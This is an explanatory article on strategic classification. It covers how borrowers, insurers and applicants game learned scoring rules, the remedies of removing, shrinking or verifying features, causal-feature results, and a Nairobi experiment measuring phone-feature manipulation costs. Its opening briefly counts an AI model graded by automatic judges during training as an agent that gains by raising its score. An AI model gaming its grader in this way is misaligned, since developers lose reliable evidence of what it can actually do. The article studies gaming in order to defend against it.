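# Removing easily manipulated features from learned decision rules: gaming resistance, accuracy and fairness

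## How decision rules are learned and why agents game them

A learned decision rule is a formula estimated from past data. It turns measured facts, called *features*, into a score, a payment or a yes-or-no decision. Lenders use such rules to set credit limits, governments use them to find poor households and set payments to health insurers, and AI developers use automatic judges to grade a model's answers during training. An *agent* is anyone or anything that gains from a better score, such as a borrower, an insurer that reports its patients' diagnoses, or an AI model whose training rewards high grades.

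Agents can often change a feature without changing the outcome it is meant to predict. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so the number of books in an applicant's home should help a school predict who will succeed. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who learn that the school counts them can buy books nobody reads, which raises the count without improving the child's prospects. Changing a feature to get a better score, with no effect on the outcome, is *gaming*. If parents read with the child instead, they might raise the outcome itself, which would be *improvement*.

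The obvious remedy is to stop counting books. Families then gain nothing by filling their attics with them, but the school also loses whatever it could learn from the count about families who never thought of gaming it.

Computer scientists call the study of such situations *strategic classification*, after the paper by Hardt and colleagues. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) surveys the field and sorts papers by the question they address: how to keep a rule accurate when agents game it, how gaming and the defences against it affect different groups, and how to reward changes that bring real improvement.

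### A linear rule fitted to past data

Suppose the school has records of three former pupils (the numbers are invented). Their homes held 20, 60 and 100 books, and their final marks were 53, 58 and 69. The mark is the *outcome*, the thing the school would like to know in advance. A linear rule predicts it like this:

predicted mark = *b* + *w* × number of books

Here *w* is the *weight* of the feature, the number of marks the rule adds for each extra book, and *b* is the intercept, the prediction for a home with no books. The usual method, least squares, is to choose the *w* and *b* that minimise the average squared gap between prediction and outcome across past pupils. For these three pupils, that gives a weight of 0.2 and an intercept of 48. The rule predicts 52, 60 and 68, so it misses by 1, 2 and 1 marks, and its average squared error is 2, the lowest any straight line can achieve on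 these records.

Rules used in practice have more features, each with its own weight, and the score is the intercept plus the sum of each feature times its weight. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formula the US government uses to pay private insurers in Medicare Advantage has 115 variables for health conditions. Some rules output the score or turn it directly into a payment, while others accept everyone whose score is above a threshold.

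Least squares uses only correlations. A weight of 0.2 means that past pupils with ten more books at home scored about two marks higher. The weight would be the same whether books cause good marks or parents who own more books also help more with homework. The method also assumes that next year's applicants will resemble the pupils in the records. But publishing the rule gives parents a reason to buy books to impress the school, which they didn't have when the records were collected.

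### The order of moves

Hardt and colleagues describe the situation as a game in which two players, Jury (the designer of the rule) and Contestant (the agent), move in a fixed order.

1. The designer fits a rule to data from before the rule existed, and publishes it.
2. Each agent looks at the rule, at its own features and at what it would cost to change them, and makes whatever change leaves it best off.
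3. The designer receives the changed features, never the originals, and applies the published rule to them.
4. The designer compares the resulting scores with the true outcomes, which gaming has left untouched.

Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds knowing what it is. The designer commits first, so a designer who understands how agents will respond can account for this when choosing the rule.

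Suppose the school from the example simply accepts or rejects each applicant. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, acceptance is worth +1 to the applicant and rejection −1, so a family will spend anything less than 2 units to turn a rejection into an acceptance. If each book costs 0.04 units, a family will buy at most 49. A school that wants to admit children whose homes originally held more than 100 books can therefore set the threshold at 150. Families that began with more than 100 will buy any books they need to reach it, and families that began with 100 or fewer will buy none, because reaching it would cost them at least 2 units. The school admits exactly the applicants it wanted, but a family with 120 books has to buy 30 more to get a place it could have had without buying any if families did not game the rule.

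This trick works only if the designer knows what books cost and all families face the same price. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change is the cost of the new state minus the cost of the old one, as it is with books. They proved that the task is NP-hard for general cost functions, so in practice no known method solves large problems in reasonable time.

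The standard model also assumes that agents know the whole rule. Podimata defends this assumption as a way to learn what is possible in the worst case, but acknowledges that real agents seldom have full information. In a repeated version of the model, the designer publishes a new rule each round and learns from the agents' responses.

### How far an agent shifts a feature

When a decision rule assigns a score instead of applying a threshold, agents have a reason to raise a feature a little even if they are far from a cut-off. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) derives how far they will raise it under a linear rule and a quadratic cost, and much of the later work on removing features uses the same set-up.

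Take one feature with weight *w*, and let the agent shift it by an amount *a*. The score rises by *w* × *a*. The shift costs the agent ½ × *c* × *a*², where *c* is the feature's *manipulation cost*: the larger *c* is, the more the agent must spend to move the feature by a given amount. If the agent values each point of score at one unit, its net gain is

*w* × *a* − ½ × *c* × *a*²

A small further shift adds *w* to the score for every unit of movement, however far the agent has already gone. The expense of that further shift is *c* × *a* per unit, which starts at zero and climbs. The agent keeps going as long as the first number exceeds the second and stops where they meet, at *c* × *a* = *w*. So the best response is

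*a* = *w* / *c*

The agent shifts the feature by its weight divided by its manipulation cost. With a weight of 2 and a cost of 4, the shift is 0.5. Stopping short of that point, or going past it, leaves the agent with less:

| Shift | Gain in score | Cost to the agent | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

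The formula does not include the agent's starting point, so applicants with low and high values of the feature both move up by 0.5 if they face the same cost. It also omits the intercept, which adds the same amount to the score whatever the agent does. The weight affects both how far the agent moves and how much each unit of movement adds to the score, so the score rises by *w* × *w* / *c* at the best response. Doubling the weight from 2 to 4 therefore doubles the shift, from 0.5 to 1, and quadruples the inflation of the score, from 1 to 4.

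With several features, the costs form a matrix, because changing one feature can make another easier or harder to change. For instance, someone who makes more phone calls will also spend more minutes talking. The best response is the inverse of this matrix times the list of weights. If the features do not interact, the best response for each feature is its weight divided by its cost.

Agents also differ in how easily they can manipulate a feature. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the same work, models this by dividing a common cost by each person's "gaming ability", which may be high for people with technical skill or spare time. If the cost is 4 for an agent with the usual gaming ability, it is 4/3 for an agent with three times that ability, who shifts the feature by 1.5 instead of 0.5.

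The quadratic form is chosen for convenience. It fits cases where each further change is harder than the last, such as making extra phone calls, where a few are easy but a few hundred are not. If effort rose in strict proportion to the shift, an agent facing a linear score would either not move at all or have no reason ever to stop. The formula also assumes that agents can change features by any amount, which suits a count of calls better than a diagnosis that is either on the record or absent.

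### Error on training data and error after manipulation

A designer can measure a rule's error on the data it was learned from, or on the data that agents submit once the rule is public. The second is the *post-manipulation error*, which has several other names in the literature, including "strategic risk" in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025).

In the school's records, the average squared error was 2. Suppose three similar families each buy 50 books before applying under the published rule. Every prediction rises by 10 marks, to 62, 70 and 78, but the children go on to earn the same 53, 58 and 69. The predictions are too high by 9, 12 and 9 marks, and the average squared error is 102.

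Kaur and colleagues give a formula that accounts for all of that number. When the rule is linear and costs are quadratic, post-manipulation error is the sum of three parts: the accuracy lost by using weights other than the best-fitting ones, the square of the score inflation that the intercept fails to cancel, and the scatter that no linear rule could predict. The school used the best-fitting weight, so the first part is zero. The inflation contributes 10², or 100, and the scatter contributes the original 2.

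The school could bring the error back down to 2 by subtracting 10 from the intercept. Kaur and colleagues show that when the designer knows the costs of gaming and every agent has the same costs, no linear rule does better than keeping the best-fitting weights and subtracting the expected inflation from everyone's score. When all agents inflate their scores equally, they waste money, but the designer loses no information.

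The situation is different when only some agents game. Suppose the family with 20 books buys 80 more and the others buy none. The school now sees two homes with 100 books each, but one child will earn 53 and the other 69. Whatever intercept or weight on books the school chooses, the rule will predict the same score for both children, because their homes have the same number of books. This scatter, which comes from differences in gaming ability, is called *manipulation noise*, and it is the main reason a designer might want to rely less on a feature or drop it.

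Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975, writing that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. A year later, the economist Robert Lucas similarly argued that patterns in past economic data can shift when policy changes. Taken literally, the law is too strong for the model above, where how far a measure decays depends on its weight, its manipulation cost and how unequal the agents are. A feature that is hard to manipulate may barely decay.

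### What the designer can do

A designer who expects gaming has four options, which can be combined. Removing a feature and shrinking its weight both lower *w* in the best response, verifying the feature raises *c*, and hiding the rule leaves agents to guess *w*. The figures below start from a weight of *w* = 2 and a cost of *c* = 4.

*Removal* means leaving the feature out and refitting the rule on the remaining features. This is the same as giving the feature a weight of zero, and since zero divided by any cost is zero, agents have no reason to shift it.

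*Shrinkage* keeps the feature but gives it a smaller weight than the best fit to past data would. At a weight of 1, the agent shifts the feature by 0.25, which raises the score by 0.25 instead of 1. Ridge regression, a common way to shrink weights, adds a penalty on the squared weights to the squared error, which pulls every weight towards zero.

Verification, through audits, document checks and stricter reporting rules, raises the cost of shifting a feature but leaves its weight unchanged. If the cost rises from 4 to 8, the agent shifts the feature by 0.25 and gains 0.5 in score. In the school's case, an inspector who checks the shelves makes it harder to lie about the number of books but does not change the price of buying them.

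The designer can also hide the rule. Agents who do not know the weight must guess it, and their shift is then the guessed weight divided by the cost. Hardt and colleagues note that fear of gaming is a common reason for secrecy, especially in credit scoring. According to Björkegren and colleagues, designers who keep a rule secret often also retrain it periodically, so that the weights adjust to what agents have learned to do. The basic model assumes that the rule is published, but later work, such as *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), studies whether it should be.

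## What makes a feature manipulable

A *manipulable feature* is one that agents can easily change without changing the true outcome. The number of books at home is an example.

### Low cost and no effect

Each condition can hold without the other. A borrower's age may help a lender predict repayment without causing it, for instance because older people have had longer to build up savings. But nobody can change their age, so a lender who checks dates of birth can use it without risk of gaming. Some other features are easy to change, but changing them also changes the outcome. Suppose that reading aloud for ten minutes each evening improves a child's marks, and that the school could observe the reading and use it to predict those marks. Parents could then easily raise the child's predicted marks, but the actual marks would rise too, so the prediction would still be about right.

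Chen, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Strategic Classification with a Light Touch Learning Classifiers that Incentivize Constructive Adaptation*, call age *immutable*, education *improvable* because more of it makes a borrower more likely to repay, and social media presence *gamable* because people can build it up without changing anything that matters to the designer. They note that a gamable feature may still help prediction and that only changes to it do harm. When they do not know how changing a feature would affect the outcome, they treat it as one the rule should not encourage people to change.

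Many features do not fit into a single group because agents can change them in more than one way. A pupil can raise an exam score by studying or by learning test-taking tricks. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) describes the general problem, which is that agents often change a visible feature by acting on something the designer cannot see. The change affects the outcome if and only if the hidden thing does, so asking whether the visible feature is a cause is sometimes meaningless. The table below therefore sorts ways of changing features rather than the features themselves.

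| Change | Cheap? | Alters the true outcome? | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Nobody can do it | No | None |
| Earning a higher income | No | Yes | Improvement |
| Writing a higher income on a form | Yes, if nobody checks | No | Misreporting |
| Buying books that nobody reads | Yes | No | Gaming |
| Raising an exam score by studying | No | Yes | Improvement |
| Raising an exam score with test-taking tricks | Yes | No | Gaming |

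Agents with a choice tend to take the easier way. Chen and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who can memorise the answers to coding problems with less effort than it takes to become a better programmer. They proved that if a linear rule gives any weight to gamable features, agents will change at least one of them. This is because, in their model, spreading changes over all the features that count takes less effort than concentrating them on the features that reflect real improvement.

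Whether a feature is manipulable depends on what agents stand to gain as well as on its manipulation cost. The shift in a feature equals its weight divided by that cost, so a feature with a cost of 10 shifts by only 0.01 at a weight of 0.1, but by 2 at a weight of 20. The same feature can be safe to use in a survey that has no consequences for respondents and badly gamed in a rule that decides who gets a mortgage.

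### Gaming, improvement and misreporting

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, gave the distinction between gaming and improvement a formal definition. They ask what an agent's outcome would have been if the agent had changed its features in response to the rule, given the features it started with. Averaging over all agents gives

improvement = average outcome after agents respond − average outcome before

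If this number is above zero, the rule encourages improvement; otherwise, it encourages gaming. Their example is a software company that screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. The company's records would show the same correlation whether skilled programmers contribute more or contributing makes people skilled. If contributing builds skill, a rule that counts contributions will produce better programmers. Otherwise, applicants will add contributions without getting better at the job.

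The definition judges a rule by its average effect, so improvement by some agents can hide gaming by others. Under this definition, a rule that counts only age also encourages gaming because it changes no outcomes, even though nobody can respond to it. Applying "gaming" and "improvement" to single changes, as the table does, is clearer.

Misreporting is gaming that changes the recorded value but not the underlying fact. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with *genuine modification*, in which the fact itself changes, whether or not the outcome changes too. Buying books and leaving them unread is genuine modification, while falsely claiming to own them is misreporting. Statisticians can use the consequences of a real change, which a false record lacks, to tell the two apart. The difference also matters for choosing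 a remedy, because the school's inspector can catch only misreporting.

A harder case arises when people report a true fact only because reporting it helps them. Suppose the school has always asked families how many books they own, and most used to guess, leaving out cookery books and boxes in the attic. Once parents learn that the answer affects their child's predicted mark, they count every book. A family that would have written 60 now writes 80. The new answer is true and the family has bought no books, but with a weight of 0.2 the child's predicted mark rises by 4 while the real mark doesn't change.

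This fits the definition of misreporting, because the recorded value changed and the fact did not, but the new record is more accurate than the old one. An inspector would confirm all 80 books. However, the school estimated its weight from careless answers and now applies it to careful ones. Health insurers can do the same by recording real diagnoses that nobody is treating. This harms the rule's accuracy just as other gaming does, but a designer who searches only for false records won't find it. Zapzalka and colleagues set the problem aside by assuming that records from before anyone had a reason to cheat are accurate.

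Agents can also pay to change a feature without lying and without changing the outcome it is used to predict. In the United States, an *authorised user* may spend on another person's credit card account without being liable for the debt, and credit scoring models have traditionally treated such accounts like the user's own. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) describes a trade known as piggybacking, in which "credit repair" companies charge applicants between $1,000 and $2,000 to join a stranger's old, well-managed account. The applicants never receive a card. Their credit records accurately list them as authorised users and their scores go up, but they are no more likely to repay a loan. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate by Brevoort and colleagues that adding one such account moves 28% of "subprime" borrowers and 35% of "near-prime" borrowers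 into a better credit category.

### The argument for using only causes

If the problem with manipulable features is that changing them doesn't change the outcome, a designer might keep only features that cause the outcome. Kühne and colleagues give the example of a car insurer that prices policies by the predicted chance of a claim. A car's colour and its number of safety features both correlate with claims, but only the safety features affect them. If the insurer counts colour, drivers can lower their premium by choosing a different colour, without becoming less likely to crash. If it counts only safety features, drivers have to add some to lower their premium, which also makes a claim less likely.

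Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Changing a feature that does not cause the outcome leaves the outcome as it was.
2. Agents gain nothing by changing a feature that has zero weight.
3. So if only causes have weight, agents will change only causes, and the outcome will change with them.
4. The relation between the causes and the outcome stays the same however agents change the causes.
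5. So a rule that was accurate on past data will still be accurate after agents respond.

The claim that agents will change only causes holds only if the designer observes those causes directly, but usually the designer has only records of them. Income affects whether a borrower repays, but the figure on the application form does not, and an applicant can change the figure without changing their income. A causes-only rule therefore gives no protection against misreporting. It can even strengthen the incentive to misreport, because dropping the other features and refitting the rule can shift some of their weight to the remaining causes.

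Even a real change to a feature that affects the outcome can make the outcome worse. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) tested this in *Causal Strategic Classification*, using a spam dataset with simulated responses. They made one feature beneficial within the range of the original data and harmful beyond it. A method that anticipated agents' responses but assumed that outcomes stay fixed moved 7.2% of cases from a good outcome to a bad one, and its accuracy was 84.0%. A method that also estimated how outcomes would change reached 92.4% accuracy.

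The claim that the relation between causes and outcome stays the same also depends on a condition. Horowitz and Rosenfeld proved it when the causes the designer can see are statistically independent of those the designer cannot see. Agents then change how many people have each income, for example, but not the chance that a person with that income repays.

If the observed and unobserved causes of an outcome are not independent, a decision rule can overestimate the effect of changing the observed one. For example, suppose a borrower's ability to repay is income plus savings, both in thousands of dollars, and the lender sees only income. If savings averaged half of income in past data, least squares gives income a weight of 1.5, of which 1 reflects income itself and 0.5 reflects the savings that usually come with it. A borrower who takes a second job to get the loan and earns 10 more raises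 the prediction by 15, but ability to repay rises by only 10 because savings have not changed. The prediction is then too high, even though income does affect ability to repay and the borrower was honest.

Even with independence, agents who respond to a rule often move into ranges where the designer has few past cases to learn from, so the estimates there are poor. Horowitz and Rosenfeld suggest collecting data after each round of responses, which fills in those ranges over time.

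### Causal knowledge and the reward of improvement

A designer who wants to keep only causes has to know which features they are, and intuition is an unreliable guide. For example, Miller and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that rewarding punctuality does not raise employees' productivity, although it sounds as if it would. They also proved that reliably designing rules that reward improvement requires working out which features are causes.

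The proof uses a hypothetical program that takes data and a description of agents' costs, and returns a rule that raises the average outcome, or reports failure if no such rule exists. Suppose we know that open-source contributions and skill are directly linked but do not know which causes which. We tell the program that skill is the outcome, that agents can change their contributions for free, and that changing anything else would cost them more than they could gain. If contributions cause skill, some rule will raise skill by rewarding the right level of contributions, so the program must return one. If skill causes contributions, changing contributions cannot affect skill, so the program must report failure. The program's output therefore tells us which causes which.

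Running the program once for every link in a network of variables would reveal the direction of each link. Observational data alone generally cannot reveal these directions, so the program would need causal information from another source, such as experiments. The proof assumes that every cause can be changed in some way that raises the average value of its effect. This holds when each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. It fails when, for example, a cause makes the outcome more variable without shifting its average.

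Miller and colleagues caution that they have not shown the task to be computationally hard, and that nothing prevents a designer from doing the causal analysis. Their theorem also concerns rewarding improvement, which goes beyond preventing gaming. A designer who only wants to prevent gaming can use features that nobody can change, which requires no causal knowledge.

The same paper shows that a rule can reward improvement without using any causes. Suppose that studying increases what a pupil knows, and that knowledge raises the exam score. The school looks only at the score, which does not cause knowledge. As in the previous section, the pupil's best response is the inverse of the cost matrix times the list of weights, here 0 for studying and 1 for the score. Let the cost matrix have 1 and 1.25 on its diagonal and −0.5 off it, where the negative entry means that studying more makes the score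 easier to raise. The best response is then to raise studying by 0.5 and the score by 1, and knowledge rises by 0.5. If studying did not make the score easier to raise, the off-diagonal entry would be zero. If both diagonal entries were also 1, the pupil would still raise the score by 1 but would not increase studying, so the whole gain would come from gaming. In the first case, if the school removed the exam score because it is not a cause, it might also remove the pupils' reason to study.

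Some researchers avoid sorting features into causes and non-causes in advance. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) argues that designers often lack the knowledge to do this. In its model, a change has some probability of improving the outcome, and which changes count as manipulation depends on the rule the designer publishes.

### When a causes-only rule makes no errors

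Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic result in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*. They proved that under certain conditions, a rule that uses only causal features makes no errors once agents have responded to it.

In this example, a lender must accept or reject applicants. Income affects repayment. Education has no effect on repayment but correlates with it, because both depend on the applicant's social background, which the lender cannot see. At very low incomes nobody repays, and at high incomes everybody does. In the ambiguous range between them, repayment depends on background.

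The lender counts only income and sets the threshold at the top of the ambiguous range. It accepts applicants above the threshold, and they repay. Applicants within the range are below the threshold at first, even though some of them would have repaid. If acceptance is worth enough to them, they raise their income to the threshold, and at that income they repay whatever their background. Applicants below the range either raise their income to the threshold and repay, or stay where they are and are rightly rejected. If the lender counted education too, some applicants could be accepted by collecting qualifications and would then default.

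In a numerical example from the same paper, the cause is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a coin flip stands for the hidden factor. On tails the outcome is good if the cause is at least 0, and on heads if it is at least −0.5, so the ambiguous range runs from −0.5 to 0. A second feature does not affect the outcome but tends to be higher on heads. The causes-only rule accepts everyone at 0 or above. If agents cannot move, it wrongly rejects everyone who got heads and lies between −0.5 and 0, which is 12.5% of the population. Its error rate falls to about 4% if they can move by up to 1/3, and to zero if they can move by 0.5. Góis and colleagues calculate that the causes-only rule is the best linear rule once agents can move by 1/3 or more. If they can move by slightly less than 1/3, a rule that also uses the second feature makes fewer errors.

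The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The causes and the hidden factor together determine the outcome with certainty.
- More of a cause never makes the outcome worse (or, for a harmful cause, less of it never does), and this is true for every value of the hidden factor.
- The ambiguous range has a limited width.
- Every agent in it is willing and able to cross it.

The last of these is the most demanding. Few borrowers can raise their income by half to get a loan, though a family can buy 49 books to get a child into a school. The theorem also assumes that agents who appear to have raised a cause have really raised it, so it does not protect against misreporting.

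Góis and colleagues tested the result on synthetic data with one cause, one non-cause and a hidden coin flip. For each budget, they searched a grid of linear rules for the one with the fewest errors after agents responded. As the budget grew, the best rule gave the non-cause less weight, and eventually none. They then chose rules for one budget and tested them on agents with another. When agents had a larger budget than the designer had planned for, the causes-only rule still made fewer errors than rules that used the non-cause.

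Real outcomes are rarely certain, and for random outcomes the paper proves a weaker result. It measures error by cross-entropy, which grows without limit as the probability a rule assigns to the actual outcome approaches zero. If a designer fits the best causes-only rule to data from before agents respond, its error after they respond is at most the uncertainty in the hidden factor plus the remaining randomness in the outcome. The error of a rule that uses all features has no such limit, because agents can break the link between the non-causes and the outcome.

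The error can still be large under this limit. If the hidden factor is a fair coin flip, it adds one bit to the limit, and the outcome can add up to one more. Predicting 50% for everyone gives an error of exactly one bit, so the guarantee can be weaker than what a designer would get by using no features.

In further simulations with random outcomes, which rule did better depended on how hard each feature was to change. When the non-cause was much easier to change than the cause, the rule that used both features did far worse than the causes-only rule. When the cause was much easier to change, agents left the non-cause alone, so it remained informative and the causes-only rule did slightly worse than the rule that used both. This agrees with the two-part definition, because a non-cause that is hard to change is not manipulable, and dropping it only loses information.

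The researchers repeated the experiments with real incomes and ages from a credit dataset, but generated the hidden factor and the outcomes themselves. Income was the cause and age was not, and the results followed the same pattern. The simulated agents could change their age, which real borrowers can't do, so these experiments are not a reason for a lender to drop age. They show only that the theory also works when features have realistic distributions.

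### Non-causes that agents cannot touch

Dropping every feature that isn't a cause of the outcome can substantially reduce accuracy. Horowitz and Rosenfeld compared rules on card fraud and spam data with simulated responses, retraining the rules over ten rounds. A rule that used only causes improved with retraining, but much less than their own method, which uses all the features and estimates how both features and outcomes will change. In another test, they picked features at random and either swapped their labels (cause or non-cause) or discarded them. Swapping labels lowered accuracy slowly, while discarding features lowered it quickly and sharply. The discarded features included real causes, so this test overstates the accuracy lost by removing only non-causes.

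How much a designer loses by removing a feature depends on what else is known about an agent. Website owners used to fill the keywords tag, a list of terms hidden from visitors, with irrelevant words to attract traffic. Google responded by leaving the tag out of its ranking and could still judge pages by their content. Authorised-user accounts are harder to replace. According to research cited by Kühne and colleagues, leaving them out of a credit score makes no statistically detectable difference to overall accuracy, but significantly lowers accuracy for applicants who have at most two accounts of their own. FICO, the credit-score developer, announced in 2007 that its next model would exclude authorised-user accounts. After warnings that this might break a rule protecting people who share accounts with a spouse, FICO gave the accounts less weight instead.

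Kühne and colleagues propose a way to safely keep some features that don't cause the outcome. They study "prediction-intervention games", in which a designer publishes a prediction rule and an agent responds by changing certain features. The designer knows which features the agent can change but may not know what the agent wants. In the hiring example, suppose that skill affects both an applicant's open-source contributions and their result on a supervised coding test. Neither causes skill, so a rule that uses only causes would drop both. But applicants can pad only their contributions. If nobody can tamper with the test, its relation to skill won't change when the company publishes its rule.

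The proposed set of features, the *stable blanket*, contains the causes of the outcome, the direct effects of the outcome that agents cannot alter either directly or by altering another effect, and the other causes of those effects. The difficulty of the coding test would belong to the last group, because it helps the company interpret the result.

They proved that, for two kinds of agent, a rule using the stable blanket is never worse than one using only the causes. The first kind tries to make the designer's error as large as possible. The second wants a high score (or a low one, like the buyer of car insurance) and weighs it against the cost of changing features. Under either rule, the average prediction equals the average outcome, whatever agents do. The second kind of agent therefore gains the same from any given change under both rules and responds in the same way. The stable-blanket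 rule then predicts better because it uses more information. For agents with other goals, the causes-only rule can do better.

The stable blanket can also leave out too much. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the outcome is a coin flip, and agents control one of its effects. Through it they can make a second effect less reliable, but at worst the second effect shows the wrong side of the coin with probability *p*, which is below one half. The stable blanket contains neither effect, so its rule predicts 50% for everyone and has an average squared error of 0.25. A rule that uses both effects has an error of at most *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 0.09 if *p* is 0.1. So a feature that agents can influence only a little may be worth keeping.

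In simulations with a linear model, a rule using all features did well when agents could change little, but its error rose sharply as they gained more freedom to change features. The errors of the causes-only rule and the stable-blanket rule stayed constant, and the stable-blanket rule had the lower error of the two.

The team also ran the game on a physical device, a tunnel with a coloured light source and sensors for infrared and visible light at three positions. They derived a yes-or-no outcome from the first infrared sensor. The rules predicted this outcome from the light's colour settings and the sensors at the other two positions. A simulated agent tried to lower the average prediction by choosing among up to 49 ways of interfering with the third pair of sensors. The agent succeeded only against the rule that used all the features, which also had the largest error when the agent had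 the most ways to interfere. The best rule used the colour settings and the second pair of sensors, which the agent could not interfere with.

A designer who relied on the device's published causal links might have missed that rule. If those links were the only ones, the sensor readings would be independent given the colour settings, and the second pair would add nothing. Statistical tests rejected this independence, perhaps because background light reaches all the sensors. Causes can be hard to identify even in a device built for experiments.

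Kühne and colleagues found the better set of features without a causal graph. They compared data from three settings of the device and looked for features whose relation to the outcome was the same in all three. The method can fail if agents change something that did not vary in the past, because that change may break a relation that held in every earlier setting.

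## Measuring manipulation costs by experiment: phone data in Kenya

A designer can measure the cost of manipulating a feature by paying people to change it and recording how much they change it. Björkegren and colleagues did this with smartphone users in Nairobi in 2019. They used the measured costs to build decision rules and, between November 2019 and January 2020, tested those rules on people who could earn more by gaming them.

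### The app and its users

Many Kenyans borrow through apps that compute credit scores from records of how they use their phones. About 27% of adults had such a loan outstanding at the time of the experiment. Some borrowers study the scores closely. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that one swindler spent months generating phone data with 30 SIM cards, worked out which phone behavior raised a lender's scores, took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

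The team built a similar app, called Smart Sensing, with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi. It recorded more than 1,000 features, such as the number of calls, the timing of texts and the battery level, but not what people said or wrote. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app instead paid people according to predictions of their income, intelligence test score and other outcomes.

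The participants were 1,557 adults who owned smartphones and could travel to the Busara Center. The team had planned to recruit about 1,200, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials in advance, but a larger budget allowed it to add more.

The researchers recorded the outcomes in a survey at enrolment or during each person's first week with the app, so nothing participants later did with their phones could change those outcomes. Every response to a rule was therefore gaming, and the experiment cannot show how a rule might encourage improvement.

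### Paying for one behaviour at a time

Every Wednesday, participants received a notification inviting them to that week's "challenge". They saw the details only after opting in, so an unattractive offer could not deter them from joining. Those who uploaded their data received 100 Kenyan shillings, about $1, plus any earnings from the challenge.

The first 19 weeks had two kinds of challenge. In control weeks, participants earned the same amount however they used their phones, which showed the researchers how each person behaved with no reason to game. In other weeks, the app offered to pay for one randomly chosen behaviour at a randomly chosen rate, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. A few offers deducted money for each action instead.

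Since the offers were random, people paid to send texts differed from everyone else only by chance, and any extra texts they sent were an effect of the payment. Since an agent's best response is the weight divided by the manipulation cost, and the weight here is the payment for each action,

manipulation cost = payment per action / average shift in the feature

If people send 25 more texts a week when each text earns 1 cent, the cost is 1/25, or 0.04.

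In a simple regression, participants sent 24.5 more texts a week (standard error 16.1) and called 0.5 more people during working hours (standard error 0.28) for each cent on offer. The first response is 49 times the second, but neither is clearly different from zero on its own. A joint test over the paid behaviours rejects the hypothesis that the payments had no effect (p < 0.001).

The full estimates combine all these weeks and allow for each person's usual behaviour and for differences in gaming ability. Paying for one behaviour sometimes changed another. People paid for missed incoming calls, for example, sent more texts, perhaps asking friends to ring them. Because 94.5% of these cross-effects were not statistically significant, the team set every cross-effect to zero, so each feature has a single cost that does not depend on what else a person changes.

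A week gave participants little time to discover clever ways of changing their features. To make up for this, Björkegren and colleagues explain in the 2020 version of the paper, they held focus groups to find the most effective ways of changing each feature, and every participant heard a discussion of how to do it at enrolment. They compare this to hiring friendly hackers to look for security holes.

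The researchers also checked the assumption of quadratic costs, which implies that doubling the payment doubles the shift. Responses rose roughly linearly with the payment, although people seemed to react less to deductions than to rewards.

### What each feature costs to change

Texts had by far the lowest manipulation cost. The last column below is 1 divided by the cost, which is how many more of each action a typical person performs in a week when paid 1 cent for each.

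| Feature | Manipulation cost | Extra per week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people not in the phone's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

According to the researchers, participants typically sent 55 texts a week, and a payment of 1 cent per text raises that count by about half. Incoming contact costs more to change than outgoing contact because it depends on other people. The difference is large for calls but tiny for texts, possibly because most texts get a reply. Complex features are also harder to change than simple counts. For example, the cost of changing the day-to-day variation in evening texts is 92.

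Costs are not always directly comparable across features, because each is measured in cents per squared unit of the feature. If the app counted texts in tens, the cost of texts would be 100 times higher, though sending them would be no harder. Comparing texts with calls is reasonable, since both are single actions, but comparing either with a second of average call length or a percentage point of time spent near the Busara office is not very informative. A common scale, such as the cost of moving each feature by one standard deviation, would avoid the problem.

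The highest cost estimates are also unreliable. When participants barely respond to a payment, the formula divides by a number close to zero, and the estimation method shrinks weak responses further towards zero to avoid fitting noise. A very high estimate can therefore mean either that people could not change the feature or that the experiment was too small to detect a change. In the online appendix by Björkegren and colleagues, the cost for average evening call length rose from 19 in the preliminary estimates to 19,761 in the final ones, while the cost for texts sent stayed at 0.035.

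### Differences in gaming ability

Participants who described their technical skills as advanced or better found it 9% easier to change features than the others did. Observable traits like this did not explain most of the variation between people. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change features twice as easily as someone at the 10th. This ratio depends partly on the researchers' judgement, because they chose how strongly to shrink noisy individual estimates towards the average.

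People differed most in how easily they could change the features that were easy to change on average. Nearly everyone found the hard features difficult, but some people shifted their text counts far more than others, so texts are the main source of manipulation noise.

This noise mattered for predicting how rules would perform. The researchers used their model to rank the rules disclosed to participants by expected error, then compared this with their ranking by actual error. A version of the model in which people differed only in technical skill did about as badly as one in which nobody gamed the rules. Adding a moderate amount of unexplained variation improved the ranking considerably, but adding too much made it worse.

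### Asking people to guess the costs

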